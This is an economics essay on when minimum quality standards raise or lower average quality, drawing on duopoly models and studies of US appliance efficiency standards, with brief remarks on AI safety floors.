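# When minimum quality standards raise or lower average quality, and what that implies for AI safety floors

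## What a minimum quality standard is and how average quality is measured

A minimum quality standard, or floor, is a rule that forbids selling a product or service below a set level of quality. Examples include medical licensing, limits on the fumes a new boiler may give off, and most American states' caps on the number of children per staff member in child care centres. A rule that bars an AI company from releasing a model until the company has tested it for dangers and put safeguards in place is a safety floor.

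Quality here means something every buyer would rather have more of at the same price, such as safety or reliability, unlike colour or style. When firms sell different levels of it, economists call this vertical differentiation. A floor directly affects the bottom of that range, but it may not raise the average, because firms that already meet the floor may change what they offer, some firms may close, and some buyers may go elsewhere.

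### Labels, taxes and liability

A label or certificate helps buyers recognise low-quality sellers but leaves those sellers in business, whereas a licensing requirement shuts them out. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions*, Berk and van Binsbergen strongly favour disclosure. They find that it increases the supply of skilled workers, while a standard reduces that supply and makes the sector as a whole worse off. Skilled producers also earn more when buyers can identify them, so they have reason to disclose their quality even if no law requires it. The analysis counts only welfare within the sector, so it leaves out harm to people who never bought the product.

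A tax leaves low quality legal but makes it more expensive. Ambec and De Donder (2021), in *Environmental Policy with Green Consumerism*, compare an emissions tax and an emissions standard that lead to the same pollution, and find that the tax always leaves a wider gap between the cleaner and the dirtier product than the standard does. The effect of a tax depends heavily on what the government taxes. Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero (1996), in *Pollution Linked to Consumption*, find that when clean and dirty versions are taxed at the same percentage of their price, both firms pollute more per unit, because the tax takes part of what they would have earned by cleaning up.

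Liability applies after the harm, when the injured party sues. Baniak and Grajzl (2014), in *Controlling Product Risks when Consumers are Heterogeneously Overconfident*, compare liability with a floor in a market where buyers underestimate danger to widely differing degrees. The floor removes the riskiest products, which are aimed at the most overconfident buyers, but firms above it take no more care than they would with no rule. Liability leads every firm to take more care, but it leaves the riskiest products on sale, and firms still take too little care if courts award less than the full harm. Using both works better than using either alone, as long as the product's benefits are not excessively large, and with liability in place the government can set the floor lower. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between the two should depend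 on whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

### Two reasons for having a floor

One reason is that buyers often cannot see quality. Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"* gives the classic account, using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so all cars sell at one price, and owners of good cars keep them. In Akerlof's example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. At any price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of *p*. Nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

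Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, turned this into an argument about floors. The blog Healthcare Economist restates the model with doctors whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Better doctors have better alternatives and need a higher fee to stay in practice, but patients cannot tell doctors apart, so all doctors get the same fee. If that fee keeps doctors up to quality *q* in practice, average quality is *q*/2. Banning doctors below a floor *L* raises the average to (*q* + *L*)/2. Patients will then pay more, and the higher fee brings in better doctors who had stayed away.

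Suppose doctors' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a doctor of quality *q* will work for any fee of at least *q*. Suppose also that the fee patients will pay is 0.9, plus the average quality, minus the share of doctors in practice. With no floor, the fee settles at 0.6, doctors from 0 to 0.6 practise, and average quality is 0.3. With a floor of 0.2, the fee settles at 0.8, doctors from 0.2 to 0.8 practise, and average quality is 0.5, with as many doctors as before. Half of the improvement comes from excluding doctors below 0.2, and half from better doctors joining.

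Yet the net benefit, which is what the care is worth to patients minus what it costs doctors, is 0.36 in both cases. In this example an extra point of quality costs doctors exactly as much as patients would pay for it, so raising average quality by two-thirds leaves people no better off overall. The same floor would produce a gain if patients valued each point at 1.5 instead of 1, and a loss if they valued it at 0.5. This fits Healthcare Economist's account, in which licensing does the most good when buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price, and quality costs little to supply. Leland claimed only that floors raise welfare in a number of cases, and warned that a profession setting its own floor will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, also found that hidden quality produces a lemons market, but that a floor may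 or may not help.

This case for a floor no longer holds if buyers can see quality. Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, describe Bockstael's earlier result that when buyers are informed and there is no other market failure, a floor only removes choices and leaves both producers and consumers worse off.

Harm often falls on people who are not party to the sale, which is another market failure that can justify a standard. Even perfect information gives buyers no more reason to consider this harm. Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, give both reasons for regulating American child care. Parents may be unable to judge the care their children get, and they may ignore its effects on others, such as the classmates whom an ill-prepared child holds back in the first year of school.

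A government worried about hidden quality should look at the quality buyers end up with, while one worried about harm to outsiders should look at the total harm done. A floor can improve one of these while worsening the other.

### What a floor can change

The lowest-quality firms must come up to the floor, or stop selling if that is unprofitable. Firms already above the floor may also reposition, either by raising their quality further to keep their distance from an improved rival and avoid a price war, or by lowering it, as the better firm does in Garella's *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (2003). Buyers may switch to a better firm or to an outside producer that the floor does not cover, or they may stop buying. Shapiro showed in 1983 that even the best-chosen standards generally exclude some items that some consumers would like to buy.

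Hotz and Xiao saw several of these at once in their data on child care centres. Where states imposed or tightened rules, there were fewer centres, especially in poorer areas, and a larger share of the remaining centres was accredited by the national association for the field. Stricter staffing rules for centres also raised the revenue of family day care homes, where one person looks after children at home under lighter rules. Hotz and Xiao take this as a sign that some children had moved there. Average quality rose among centres but probably fell for the children who moved.

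### Measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the unweighted mean: add up the quality of every product on sale and divide by the number of products. It counts a product that hardly anyone buys as much as the market leader. The sales-weighted mean corrects for that and is the usual meaning of "average quality". If firm *i* has quality *qᵢ* and a share *sᵢ* of all units sold, then

Q = Σ *sᵢqᵢ*

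The worst and best products on sale are also worth measuring separately, because a floor acts directly on the worst and can lower the quality of the best. All of these measures leave out people who no longer buy. Quality per potential buyer counts them by averaging quality over the whole population, including people who buy nothing or buy from an outside producer. This requires a value for the quality of going without, and zero is often wrong, since a child who leaves a childcare centre may be looked after by a grandparent.

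Total harm is units sold times harm per unit, summed over firms. This measure works for pollution, where the harm from each unit adds up. For a single disaster that any one of several AI developers could cause, the relevant measure is instead the probability that at least one of them causes it.

Suppose a market has 100 potential buyers and three firms. Firm A sells 50 units of quality 3, firm B sells 30 of quality 5, and firm C sells 20 of quality 9. Each unit does harm equal to 10 minus its quality. The government sets a floor of 4. Firm A cannot meet it at a profit and closes. Half of its customers switch to B and the other half stop buying. Firm C now faces less competition and lowers its quality from 9 to 8.

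| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst product on sale | 3 | 5 |
| Best product on sale | 9 | 8 |
| Unweighted mean | 5.67 | 6.5 |
| Sales-weighted mean | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Quality per potential buyer (going without = 0) | 4.8 | 4.35 |
| Total harm | 520 | 315 |

The sales-weighted mean rises by a full point, and no firm has improved its product. To see where the point comes from, split the change into a part due to changed qualities and a part due to changed shares. With a prime mark for values after the floor,

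Q′ − Q = Σ *sᵢ*′(*qᵢ*′ − *qᵢ*) + Σ (*sᵢ*′ − *sᵢ*)*qᵢ*

The first sum weights each surviving firm's change in quality by its new share. The second weights the change in each firm's share by its old quality. It uses old qualities because a firm that has closed has no new one. In the example, C's cut contributes −0.27 and the shift in shares contributes +1.27. The only firm that changed its product made it worse, so the one-point rise is not evidence that the floor made firms try harder.

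Total harm fell by 205, but 175 of that is harm that the 25 people who stopped buying used to cause, so the result depends heavily on what those people do next. Suppose they turn to an outside producer. If its product has quality 1, quality per potential buyer is 4.6, still below where it started, and total harm is 540, more than with no floor. The floor lowers total harm only if the outside product's quality is above 1.8. A regulator who surveys only the firms subject to the floor will report an average quality of 5.8 whatever the outside producer sells.

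### Cleaner products, more pollution

In that example, harm could grow because buyers left for a worse product, but it can also grow because a floor brings in new buyers. *Environmental Policy in a Green Market* (Moraga-Gonzalez and Padrón-Fumero, 2002) found that a limit on emissions per unit makes both the cleaner and the dirtier product cleaner, but raises sales so much that total emissions rise.

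In a 1996 working paper by Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero, two firms each choose how much their product will pollute, from 0 up to 1 for the dirtiest version, and then choose prices. Cutting emissions to *e* costs a firm *k*(1 − *e*)²/2 however many units it sells, so a higher *k* makes cleaning up more expensive. Buyers differ in how much they care about pollution. With no limit on emissions, the cleaner firm serves 52 per cent of potential buyers, the dirtier firm serves 26 per cent, and the 21 per cent who care least buy nothing. Because the cleaner firm sells twice as much, it pollutes more in total than the dirtier firm once *k* is above about 0.46.

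Now the government sets a limit slightly below the dirtier firm's emissions, so that firm has to clean up. The cleaner firm also cleans up a little more to keep its product distinct, but further cuts are expensive because it has already made large ones, so the gap narrows. With more similar products, the firms compete harder on price, and buyers get more cleanliness for their money. Some people who had been buying nothing start to buy, and the units they buy add pollution.

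Whether a limit raises or lowers total emissions depends on *k*. In the paper's equations with *k* = 1, a limit of 0.936 per unit on a firm that had been emitting 0.952 leads the cleaner firm to cut its emissions from 0.747 to 0.744 per unit. The share of people buying rises from 78.7 to 80 per cent, and total emissions rise from 0.642 to 0.646. When cleaning is cheaper, at *k* = 0.4, a limit with the same effect on sales requires a much larger cut per unit, and total emissions fall from 0.423 to 0.416. For a small tightening, total emissions rise if *k* is above about 0.61 and fall if it is below. The paper's formal proposition guarantees a rise only for *k* above 37.97, but its equations give one at much lower values. The abstract of the 2002 article includes no cost condition.

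The effect is small in the model. Sales can grow by only about 5 per cent before the limit eliminates the dirtier firm's profit, and total emissions must grow by less than that because every unit is cleaner.

It also depends on what the new buyers were doing before. The calculation counts no pollution from people who buy from neither firm. In a footnote, Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero suggest instead that these people use an ordinary version of the product, as Spanish buyers who pass over recycled paper buy regular paper. Each new customer then switches from a dirtier product to a cleaner one. If the ordinary version has the maximum emissions of 1, and *k* = 1, the same limit lowers total pollution from 0.854 to 0.846. It lowers the total at every other value of *k* too, because both firms' products get cleaner and more people use them.

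## How a floor can push better firms to raise quality

In Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero's pollution model, the cleaner firm goes further than the limit requires to keep its product distinct from its improved rival's. Ronnen (1991) had already shown in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* that this kind of rivalry can itself justify a floor.

Buyers in Ronnen's model know the quality of what they are buying, so this reason for a floor doesn't depend on hidden quality. Bockstael's result that a floor can only hurt informed buyers assumes no other market failure, but in Ronnen's model there are only two sellers, and each can charge well above cost as long as their products differ.

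### Quality first, then price

Each firm chooses a quality and pays for it. Then, knowing both qualities, the firms set prices at the same time. Quality *s* has a fixed cost of *s*²/2, which, like research spending, does not depend on how many units the firm sells. Making one more unit costs nothing.

Buyers' taste for quality, *v*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer gets *v* × *s* minus the price from a product of quality *s*, and zero from buying nothing. The better product has quality *H* and price *P*, and the worse product has quality *L* and price *p*. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz 2005) gives the formulas for this model.

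A buyer picks the better product if the extra quality is worth more than the extra price, so if *v* is above (*P* − *p*)/(*H* − *L*). A buyer whose *v* is below that but above *p*/*L* picks the worse one. Everyone else buys nothing. Each firm's most profitable price then depends on the other's:

*P* = (*H* − *L* + *p*)/2 and *p* = *PL*/(2*H*)

Solving the two together gives

*P* = 2*H*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*) and *p* = *L*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)

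Both prices shrink to zero as *L* approaches *H*, because identical products leave buyers nothing to compare but price. At these prices the better firm sells 2*H*/(4*H* − *L*) units and the worse firm *H*/(4*H* − *L*), so the better firm always sells exactly twice as much. Multiplying price by sales gives each firm's revenue:

- Better firm: 4*H*²(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)²
- Worse firm: *HL*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)²

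In choosing quality, each firm looks ahead to these revenues. It keeps improving its product until a little more quality would bring in only as much revenue as it costs. With a cost of *s*²/2, the extra cost of quality at level *s* is simply *s*, so the two conditions are

4*H*(4*H*² − 3*HL* + 2*L*²)/(4*H* − *L*)³ = *H*

*H*²(4*H* − 7*L*)/(4*H* − *L*)³ = *L*

The solution is *H* = 0.2533 and *L* = 0.0482. The better product has more than five times the quality of the worse one, although the firms have identical costs. The worse firm keeps its quality far below its rival's because a smaller gap would bring down prices.

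### What a floor of 0.08 does

Suppose the government bans products with quality below 0.08. The worse firm has to raise its quality by about two-thirds. The better firm already has three times the required quality, but it now earns less because its product stands out less.

The floor lowers the better firm's revenue but increases the revenue it gains from further improvement. Before the floor, at *H* = 0.2533, extra quality brought in revenue at a rate of 0.2533, which matched the rate at which it added cost. With the rival at 0.08, the revenue rate at that quality rises to 0.2601 while the cost rate is unchanged. The better firm therefore improves until the two rates are equal again, at *H* = 0.2596. The two qualities are strategic complements for the better firm, meaning that it improves when its rival does.

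| | No floor | Floor of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Better product's quality | 0.2533 | 0.2596 |
| Worse product's quality | 0.0482 | 0.0800 |
| Better product's price | 0.1077 | 0.0973 |
| Worse product's price | 0.0103 | 0.0150 |
| People buying the better product | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| People buying the worse product | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| People buying nothing | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Sales-weighted average quality | 0.1850 | 0.1997 |
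| Better firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 |
| Worse firm's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Buyers' total benefit, net of price | 0.0432 | 0.0528 |

Average quality rises by about 0.015, or 8 per cent. The better firm always has two-thirds of sales, so none of this gain comes from changes in market share. About 0.011 comes from the worse firm meeting the floor, and about 0.004, less than a third of the total, comes from the better firm raising its quality in response. That response restores only a fifth of the quality lead the better firm lost because of the floor.

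Every buyer gains. The better product improves and costs 10 per cent less. The worse product costs 46 per cent more but has 66 per cent more quality, and even the old customer who cares least about quality is better off. Some buyers move up to the better product, and some people who had bought nothing start to buy. Ronnen proves more generally that, compared with no rule, all consumers are better off, more of them buy, and every buyer chooses a higher quality. In Ronnen's model, an appropriately chosen floor raises total welfare even if nobody outside the sale benefits. The case for a floor is stronger for safety products, because they do benefit others.

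The floor cuts the better firm's profit by 22 per cent and the worse firm's by 44 per cent. With both firms still in the market, buyers gain more than the firms lose, and total welfare rises by about 5 per cent. As Pezzino (2006) explains in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, a very mild floor can raise the worse firm's profit, because it commits that firm to a higher quality and its rival raises its own quality further in response. In this example that gain is tiny and disappears once the floor passes about 0.0485. Above about 0.096 the worse firm cannot cover its costs, and if it leaves, the better firm no longer has a rival pushing it to raise quality.

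### When better quality makes each unit dearer

Research is a fixed cost, but thicker insulation or an extra member of staff adds to the cost of every unit sold. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) analyses a floor when quality raises unit costs in this way. The better firm again raises its quality, but it is no longer certain that all buyers gain. According to the description of this result in *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995), all buyers gain if the floor narrows the quality gap between the products enough, and otherwise only the worse firm's customers gain.

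The type of cost also affects the result. Ecchia and Lambertini's *Full vs Partial Market Coverage with Minimum Quality Standards* assumes that a unit of quality *q* costs *q*² to make. With tastes again running from 0 to 1, the firms choose qualities of 0.410 and 0.199 without a floor. The floor that maximises total welfare is 0.282, and the better firm responds by raising its quality to 0.455. Sales-weighted average quality rises from 0.294 to 0.352, a larger proportional gain than in Ronnen's example, though the floor is also much more demanding.

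But the worse product now costs 55 per cent more for 41 per cent more quality. The share of people who buy anything falls from 62 to 59 per cent, whereas it rose in the fixed-cost example. Buyers with tastes for quality between about 0.38 and 0.51 lose, either because they stop buying or because the extra quality is worth less to them than the extra price. The worse firm's profit rises by 7 per cent and the better firm's falls by 40 per cent. Total welfare rises by less than 1 per cent, so the floor mostly redistributes money and quality.

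A floor can also shift buyers towards the worse product, which holds down average quality. In their 1995 paper, Ecchia and Lambertini assume that everyone must buy one product or the other. Without a floor the firms split the market equally, and with the best floor the better firm keeps only 36 per cent of it. With the paper's cost parameter set to 1, improvements in the two products raise average quality by 0.25, but the shift of buyers lowers it by 0.11. Ecchia and Lambertini conclude that the better firm's customers can lose. However, they compare the group's total benefit with and without the floor, and the group is smaller with it. Calculating the effect on each buyer from the paper's own prices and qualities shows that everyone is slightly better off.

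### What the result depends on

For a mildly restrictive floor to raise total welfare, firms must compete hard on price. If they instead choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, competition is gentler, and Valletti (2000) found that such a floor always lowers total welfare. According to Pezzino, average quality still rises and the better firm still improves its product, but both firms lose profit, and their losses exceed the buyers' gains.

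The effect of a floor also depends on the number of firms. Pezzino adds a third firm to the market in which firms choose quantities, and finds that a floor leads the best firm to raise its quality and the middle one to lower its quality slightly, while average quality still rises. Scarpa showed in 1998 that when three firms compete on price, the best one lowers its quality.

Timing can also undo the benefit. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) find that both firms raise quality when the government sets the floor first. If the better firm can commit to a quality before then, it induces the government to set a weaker floor, and welfare falls.

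Buyers must also be able to notice differences in quality. The better firm spends more on quality because buyers will pay for it. If they cannot tell a product just above the floor from one far above it, the better firm gains nothing by raising quality further.

### American appliance standards, 2001 to 2011

The best evidence on these predictions comes from kitchen and laundry appliances. US federal standards cap the energy a new appliance may use, with higher caps for larger appliances. The government also runs ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label for the most efficient models. A few manufacturers make most of the appliances, so the market is fairly close to Ronnen's assumptions. The government tightened the standards for different appliances in different years, which lets researchers compare the appliances.

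Houde and Spurlock (2015), in *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Improve Quality?*, studied six kinds of appliance, including clothes washers, dishwashers and refrigerators, using monthly sales and revenue for individual models from a large sample of shops. They inferred quality from what people bought. If two models cost the same and one outsells the other, buyers must think it better. They adjusted for price, how long a model had been on sale, and how many similar models it competed with. On the resulting scale, one point is worth about $222 to a buyer.

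To adjust for price, Houde and Spurlock assumed that a 1 per cent price rise cuts a model's sales by about 2.25 per cent. They did so because shops discount old stock just as it runs out, which can make low prices appear to go with low sales in the raw data. Assuming a much weaker or much stronger response gave broadly the same pattern, although the dollar values changed a great deal.

To isolate the effect of a new standard, they compared models that left the market around the time it took effect with models that arrived then. The simplest version uses only this comparison. The strictest version also removes changes common to all appliances in a given year, and compares only models from the same product line, meaning the same manufacturer, brand, size and price range, and for washers the same door type. The table gives their estimates for the three times the minimum standard itself was tightened.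 An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Standard and type of model | Quality, simplest comparison | Quality, strictest comparison | Quality apart from energy savings, strictest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washers 2004, no label | +1.30* | +0.47 | −1.05* |
| Washers 2004, ENERGY STAR | +3.03* | +1.58* | +0.23 |
| Washers 2007, no label | +3.29* | +3.16* | +2.66* |
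| Washers 2007, ENERGY STAR | +3.31* | +2.19* | +2.64* |
| Dishwashers 2010, no label | +1.17* | +0.41 | −0.09 |
| Dishwashers 2010, ENERGY STAR | −1.34 | −0.90 | −0.69 |

Washers improved a great deal in 2007 by all of these comparisons. The gains in 2004, and the gain for ordinary dishwashers in 2010, are much less certain. Prices barely moved, so buyers clearly benefited where quality improved. Ordinary washers were about 13 per cent cheaper after the 2004 standard in the simplest comparison, but only 3 per cent cheaper in the strictest, which is indistinguishable from no change.

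### The part of washer quality that fell

Overall quality includes the value of lower energy bills. The last column of the table subtracts that value, assuming that buyers discount future savings at 5 per cent a year. Houde and Spurlock found that washer buyers discounted them at 32 to 62 per cent, so the column probably subtracts too much and understates the other kinds of quality.

Apart from their energy savings, ordinary washers became worse in 2004. The government had planned to tighten the standard in one large step, but manufacturers objected to the cost, and the two sides agreed on a large step in 2004 and a smaller one in 2007. Houde and Spurlock think the 2004 step was so demanding that manufacturers gave up other features to meet it. They point to many complaints and class-action lawsuits over front-loading washers made between 2001 and 2008. By 2007 manufacturers had apparently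 learned how to build efficient washers that people liked.

To see what had improved, Houde and Spurlock took more than 45 features from washers' manuals, such as spin speed and steam cleaning, and used a statistical method to keep only those that best predicted quality. When they removed energy use, quality still rose after 2004 and again after 2007. When they also removed machine size, quality stayed flat until 2007 and then fell, even though manufacturers were adding more features and trademarked technologies.

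So American washers became larger and more efficient, but somewhat worse in other respects. The rule may be partly responsible for the larger size, because it allows bigger machines more energy, so manufacturers can comply by adding capacity. Buyers valued the extra space, but a regulator who cared about the other qualities would have missed their decline by looking only at the overall score.

### Two more studies

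Brucal and Roberts (2016), in *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?*, reach a similar conclusion about washers with a simpler method. They track each model's price from month to month, which holds quality constant, and combine the changes into an index. If the average price falls by less than the index, people must be buying better washers. Between 2002 and 2011 the index fell by $464, while the average price stayed roughly flat.

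Constant-quality washer prices fell fastest around the dates when standards changed. In the year centred on January 2007, they fell by 1.8 per cent a month, compared with 0.8 per cent in the year before. The quality index rose by 2 per cent a month, compared with 0.7 per cent. Tighter washer standards reduced constant-quality prices by an extra 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points a month relative to refrigerators and room air conditioners. The extra gain in quality was smaller and not statistically significant. Brucal and Roberts regard these comparisons as conservative because manufacturers also launched new refrigerators at the time, so the washer rules may have affected the comparison group too.

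The third study, *Confronting Regulatory Cost and Quality Expectations* (Taylor, Spurlock and Yang, 2015), compares what the government expected from efficiency standards for five large appliances with what happened. It is a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future. The Department of Energy had significantly overestimated the prices buyers would face. After a new standard, people generally bought appliances more efficient than it required. In independent tests, aspects of quality that the government did not regulate often improved around the same time, and reliability generally improved over the years of regulation. The department had also thought one washer standard would probably eliminate the most common design, but manufacturers adapted that design within a few years.

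The three studies are less independent than they look. Houde and Spurlock's study and Brucal and Roberts's study use sales data from the same market research company, and Spurlock co-wrote two of the three. The Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory supported Brucal and Roberts's research and employed Spurlock. The studies' agreement shows that the pattern does not depend on one statistical method, but a flaw in the underlying data could affect all of them.

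### Other explanations for the improvement

Appliances might have improved anyway. Manufacturers were selling front-loading washers before 2004, and typical washers were already gaining features. Houde and Spurlock's estimate for ordinary washers in 2004 drops from 1.30 to 0.96 points when they remove changes common to all appliances in the same year, and to 0.47 when they also compare within product lines. The 2007 estimate hardly changes. General progress can therefore explain much of the 2004 gain, but it explains the 2007 gain poorly unless washers had a breakthrough of their own that year.

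Regulators may also have set standards when the industry was already prepared to meet them. The law requires standards to be technically feasible and economically justified, and manufacturers helped to negotiate the 2004 and 2007 steps. Quality would then have improved after each standard whether or not the standard caused the improvement. None of the comparisons can fully rule this out, because the government did not choose the dates and levels at random.

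New launches are a harder problem. Firms with some market power would normally spread launches over the year so that each new model gets attention, but a new standard makes every manufacturer launch at once. The average age of washers on sale fell sharply in 2004 and 2007, and newly launched models sell differently from older ones. Adjusting for a model's age changed Houde and Spurlock's results more than any other choice they made. Without it, the jump in January 2004 is much bigger.

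The timing of the standards adds to this difficulty. All three of the tighter minimum standards took effect in January, when the company that collected the sales data sometimes changed the shops and models it tracked. Houde and Spurlock attribute some sudden January jumps in freezers and refrigerators to such changes. Adjusting for age removes the false jumps in the other appliances, but a sharp break on the chart in January 2004 or 2007 is still weaker evidence of a standard's effect than a break in, say, May would be.

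### Whether competition was the cause

Even if the standards did improve washers, they may not have done so in the way Ronnen describes. Brucal and Roberts found that rivals' new washers had no significant effect on the price of a manufacturer's existing ones. Prices did fall when the same manufacturer launched new washers. A drop in the average age of its other models from 16 to 9 months was associated with a 5 per cent lower price. They conclude that standards forced manufacturers to innovate, and that the new models then took sales from the same manufacturer's older ones.

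This evidence counts against the competition explanation, but not decisively. Ronnen's mechanism depends on how close rival products are in quality, and the average age of rivals' models is only a rough guide to that. When Brucal and Roberts grouped washers by brand instead of by manufacturer, the age of other brands' models did matter, but large manufacturers own several brands, so some of those rivals belonged to the same company. Dryers showed a similar pattern even though no dryer standard changed. Brucal and Roberts suggest this is because people often buy washers and dryers together.

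A more direct test is whether products already well above the floor became better when the floor rose. ENERGY STAR washers did improve when the floor rose in 2004 and 2007, but the government tightened the label's requirements on the same days, so the label could explain the whole improvement. Dishwashers are the closest the data come to a clean test, because only the minimum standard changed in January 2010. In Houde and Spurlock's estimates, the electricity use of ENERGY STAR dishwashers did not measurably change, and their overall quality was flat or lower. However, the label's requirements had risen five months earlier, so manufacturers may already have made their improvements before then.

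## How a floor can lead better firms to lower quality

In some markets, when one firm improves its quality, quality becomes less profitable for its rival, so the rival cuts back. The two firms' qualities are then strategic substitutes. This could explain any decline in the quality of ENERGY STAR dishwashers after the 2010 standard, which Houde and Spurlock's estimates leave possible.

### When buyers also care about brand

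In Ronnen's model all buyers agree on which product is better, so two products of equal quality would sell at cost. Garella adds a difference on which buyers disagree, such as style or brand. Two firms stand at opposite ends of a line one unit long, and buyers are spread evenly along it according to which brand they prefer. A buyer at distance *x* from a firm gets

*v* + *θ* − *tx* − *p*

from its product, where *θ* is its quality, *p* its price and *v* the value of having any version at all. The number *t* measures how much buyers care about brand. Everyone buys one unit.

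The order of choices and the fixed cost of quality are as in Ronnen's model. Quality costs firm 1 *θ*₁²/2 and firm 2 *αθ*₂²/2, with *α* above 1. Firm 1 can therefore improve more cheaply, and it becomes the quality leader. If making a unit costs *c*, the firms end up charging

*p*₁ = *c* + *t* + (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/3 and *p*₂ = *c* + *t* − (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/3

and the leader's share of buyers is 1/2 + (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/(6*t*). Firms with equal quality would still charge *t* above cost, because each has buyers who prefer its brand. A rival that catches up therefore does the leader less damage than in Ronnen's model, and the leader has less reason to pull away.

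An improvement lets the leader charge a little more on every unit and also wins it some buyers. Both gains are worth more to a firm with many customers and a wide margin. A better rival takes away some of each, so the next improvement earns less while its cost stays the same. At quality *θ*₁, extra quality brings in revenue at the rate (3*t* + *θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/(9*t*) and adds cost at the rate *θ*₁. The two are equal when

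*θ*₁ = (3*t* − *θ*₂)/(9*t* − 1)

This is the leader's best reply to its rival's quality. For every point the rival gains, the leader cuts 1/(9*t* − 1) points.

### When the average falls and when it rises

When *t* = 0.25 and *α* = 2, the leader chooses a quality of 0.556 and the weaker firm chooses 0.056 if there is no floor. If the government sets a floor of 0.10, the leader's marginal revenue from quality at its old quality level falls from 0.556 to 0.536. Its marginal cost there is still 0.556, so it cuts its quality to (0.75 − 0.10)/1.25 = 0.52.

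Sales-weighted average quality falls from 0.472 to 0.428. The weaker firm's improvement adds 0.010, the leader's quality cut subtracts 0.028, and the shift of buyers towards the weaker firm subtracts 0.027. The unweighted mean rises slightly, as it always does in this model, because the leader never cuts quality by as much as the weaker firm improves it.

The leader's remaining customers are worse off, because their product's quality falls by 0.036 and its price by only 0.027. The weaker firm's old customers gain, but there are far fewer of them, and buyers as a group lose. The leader's profit falls by 12 per cent, and the weaker firm's rises by 31 per cent. Garella points out that if high quality also benefits people other than the buyer and seller, the lower average quality is a further loss.

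As the floor rises, average quality keeps falling until the floor reaches about 0.31. From one-third upwards, both firms offer exactly the minimum quality, so the average equals the floor. The weaker firm cannot cover its costs if the floor is above about 0.354, so no floor that keeps both firms in business brings the average back to 0.472.

With *t* = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, a floor raises the average:

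| | *t* = 0.25, no floor | *t* = 0.25, floor of 0.10 | *t* = 0.5, no floor | *t* = 0.5, floor of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Weaker firm's quality | 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.139 | 0.180 |
| Leader's share of buyers | 83% | 78% | 58% | 57% |
| Sales-weighted average | 0.472 | 0.428 | 0.285 | 0.292 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.306 | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.279 |

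When buyers care more about brand, the leader reacts less, cutting its quality by 0.29 points rather than 0.8 for each point its rival gains. It also has fewer customers, so its cut has less effect on the average. Its quality lead is smaller too, so a buyer who switches to the weaker firm gives up less. With *α* at 2, a floor just above the weaker firm's quality lowers the average if *t* is below about 0.41 and raises it if *t* is higher. Garella writes that such a floor lowers the average whatever the weaker firm's costs, but the paper's own formula gives a rise at *t* = 0.5.

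These three influences can be put together. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of the leader and the weaker firm, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ their qualities. For each point by which a mild floor raises the weaker firm's quality, let *k* be the leader's cut and *m* the share of buyers it loses. The average then changes by

*s*₂ − *ks*₁ − *m*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)

which is −1.1 in the first case and +0.14 in the second.

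In Farzin and Akao (2013), *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, the firms' quality choices are substitutes even without price competition, because an improvement by one firm lowers what the other can earn from improving. Buyers are all alike, and each firm's output is fixed in the short run. Because market shares cannot change, *m* is zero, and average quality falls whenever *k* is greater than *s*₂/*s*₁. A leader with three-quarters of the market therefore lowers the average if it cuts its quality by more than a third of a point for each point the weaker firm gains. Farzin and Akao also find that a floor high enough to make both firms just comply can leave average quality lower than with no rule.

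### More firms, and competition on quantity

A leader can also cut quality without brand loyalty. Scarpa's 1998 model, which Pezzino restates with numbers, adds a third firm to Ronnen's market. Without a floor, the three firms' qualities are 0.253, 0.050 and 0.0095 on the scale of the earlier example. When a floor raises the worst product, the middle firm can improve to move away from it, but this brings the firm closer to the best one and raises its quality costs. It still improves, by 0.23 points for each point the floor adds at the bottom. The best firm now has a stronger rival just below it, which makes top quality less profitable, so it cuts quality by 0.06 points. The sales-weighted average falls by 0.12 points.

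In Pezzino's equations, average quality falls because market shares shift, although Pezzino attributes the fall to the leader's quality cut. Changes in the three products' quality, weighted by their shares, would raise the average by 0.16 points. Shifts in market share lower it by 0.28, because the improved cheaper products bring in new buyers and the leader's share falls. Quality per potential buyer, counting people who buy nothing as zero, rises by 0.14. So the average falls partly because people who used to go without now own a poor product, which may be better than having none if the product is a fire alarm.

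The fall in average quality is also small. The worst firm cannot survive a floor above about 0.0187, and if average quality kept falling at the same rate, a floor that high would lower it by less than 1 per cent. Buyers as a group gain in this model, all three firms lose profit, and total welfare falls slightly.

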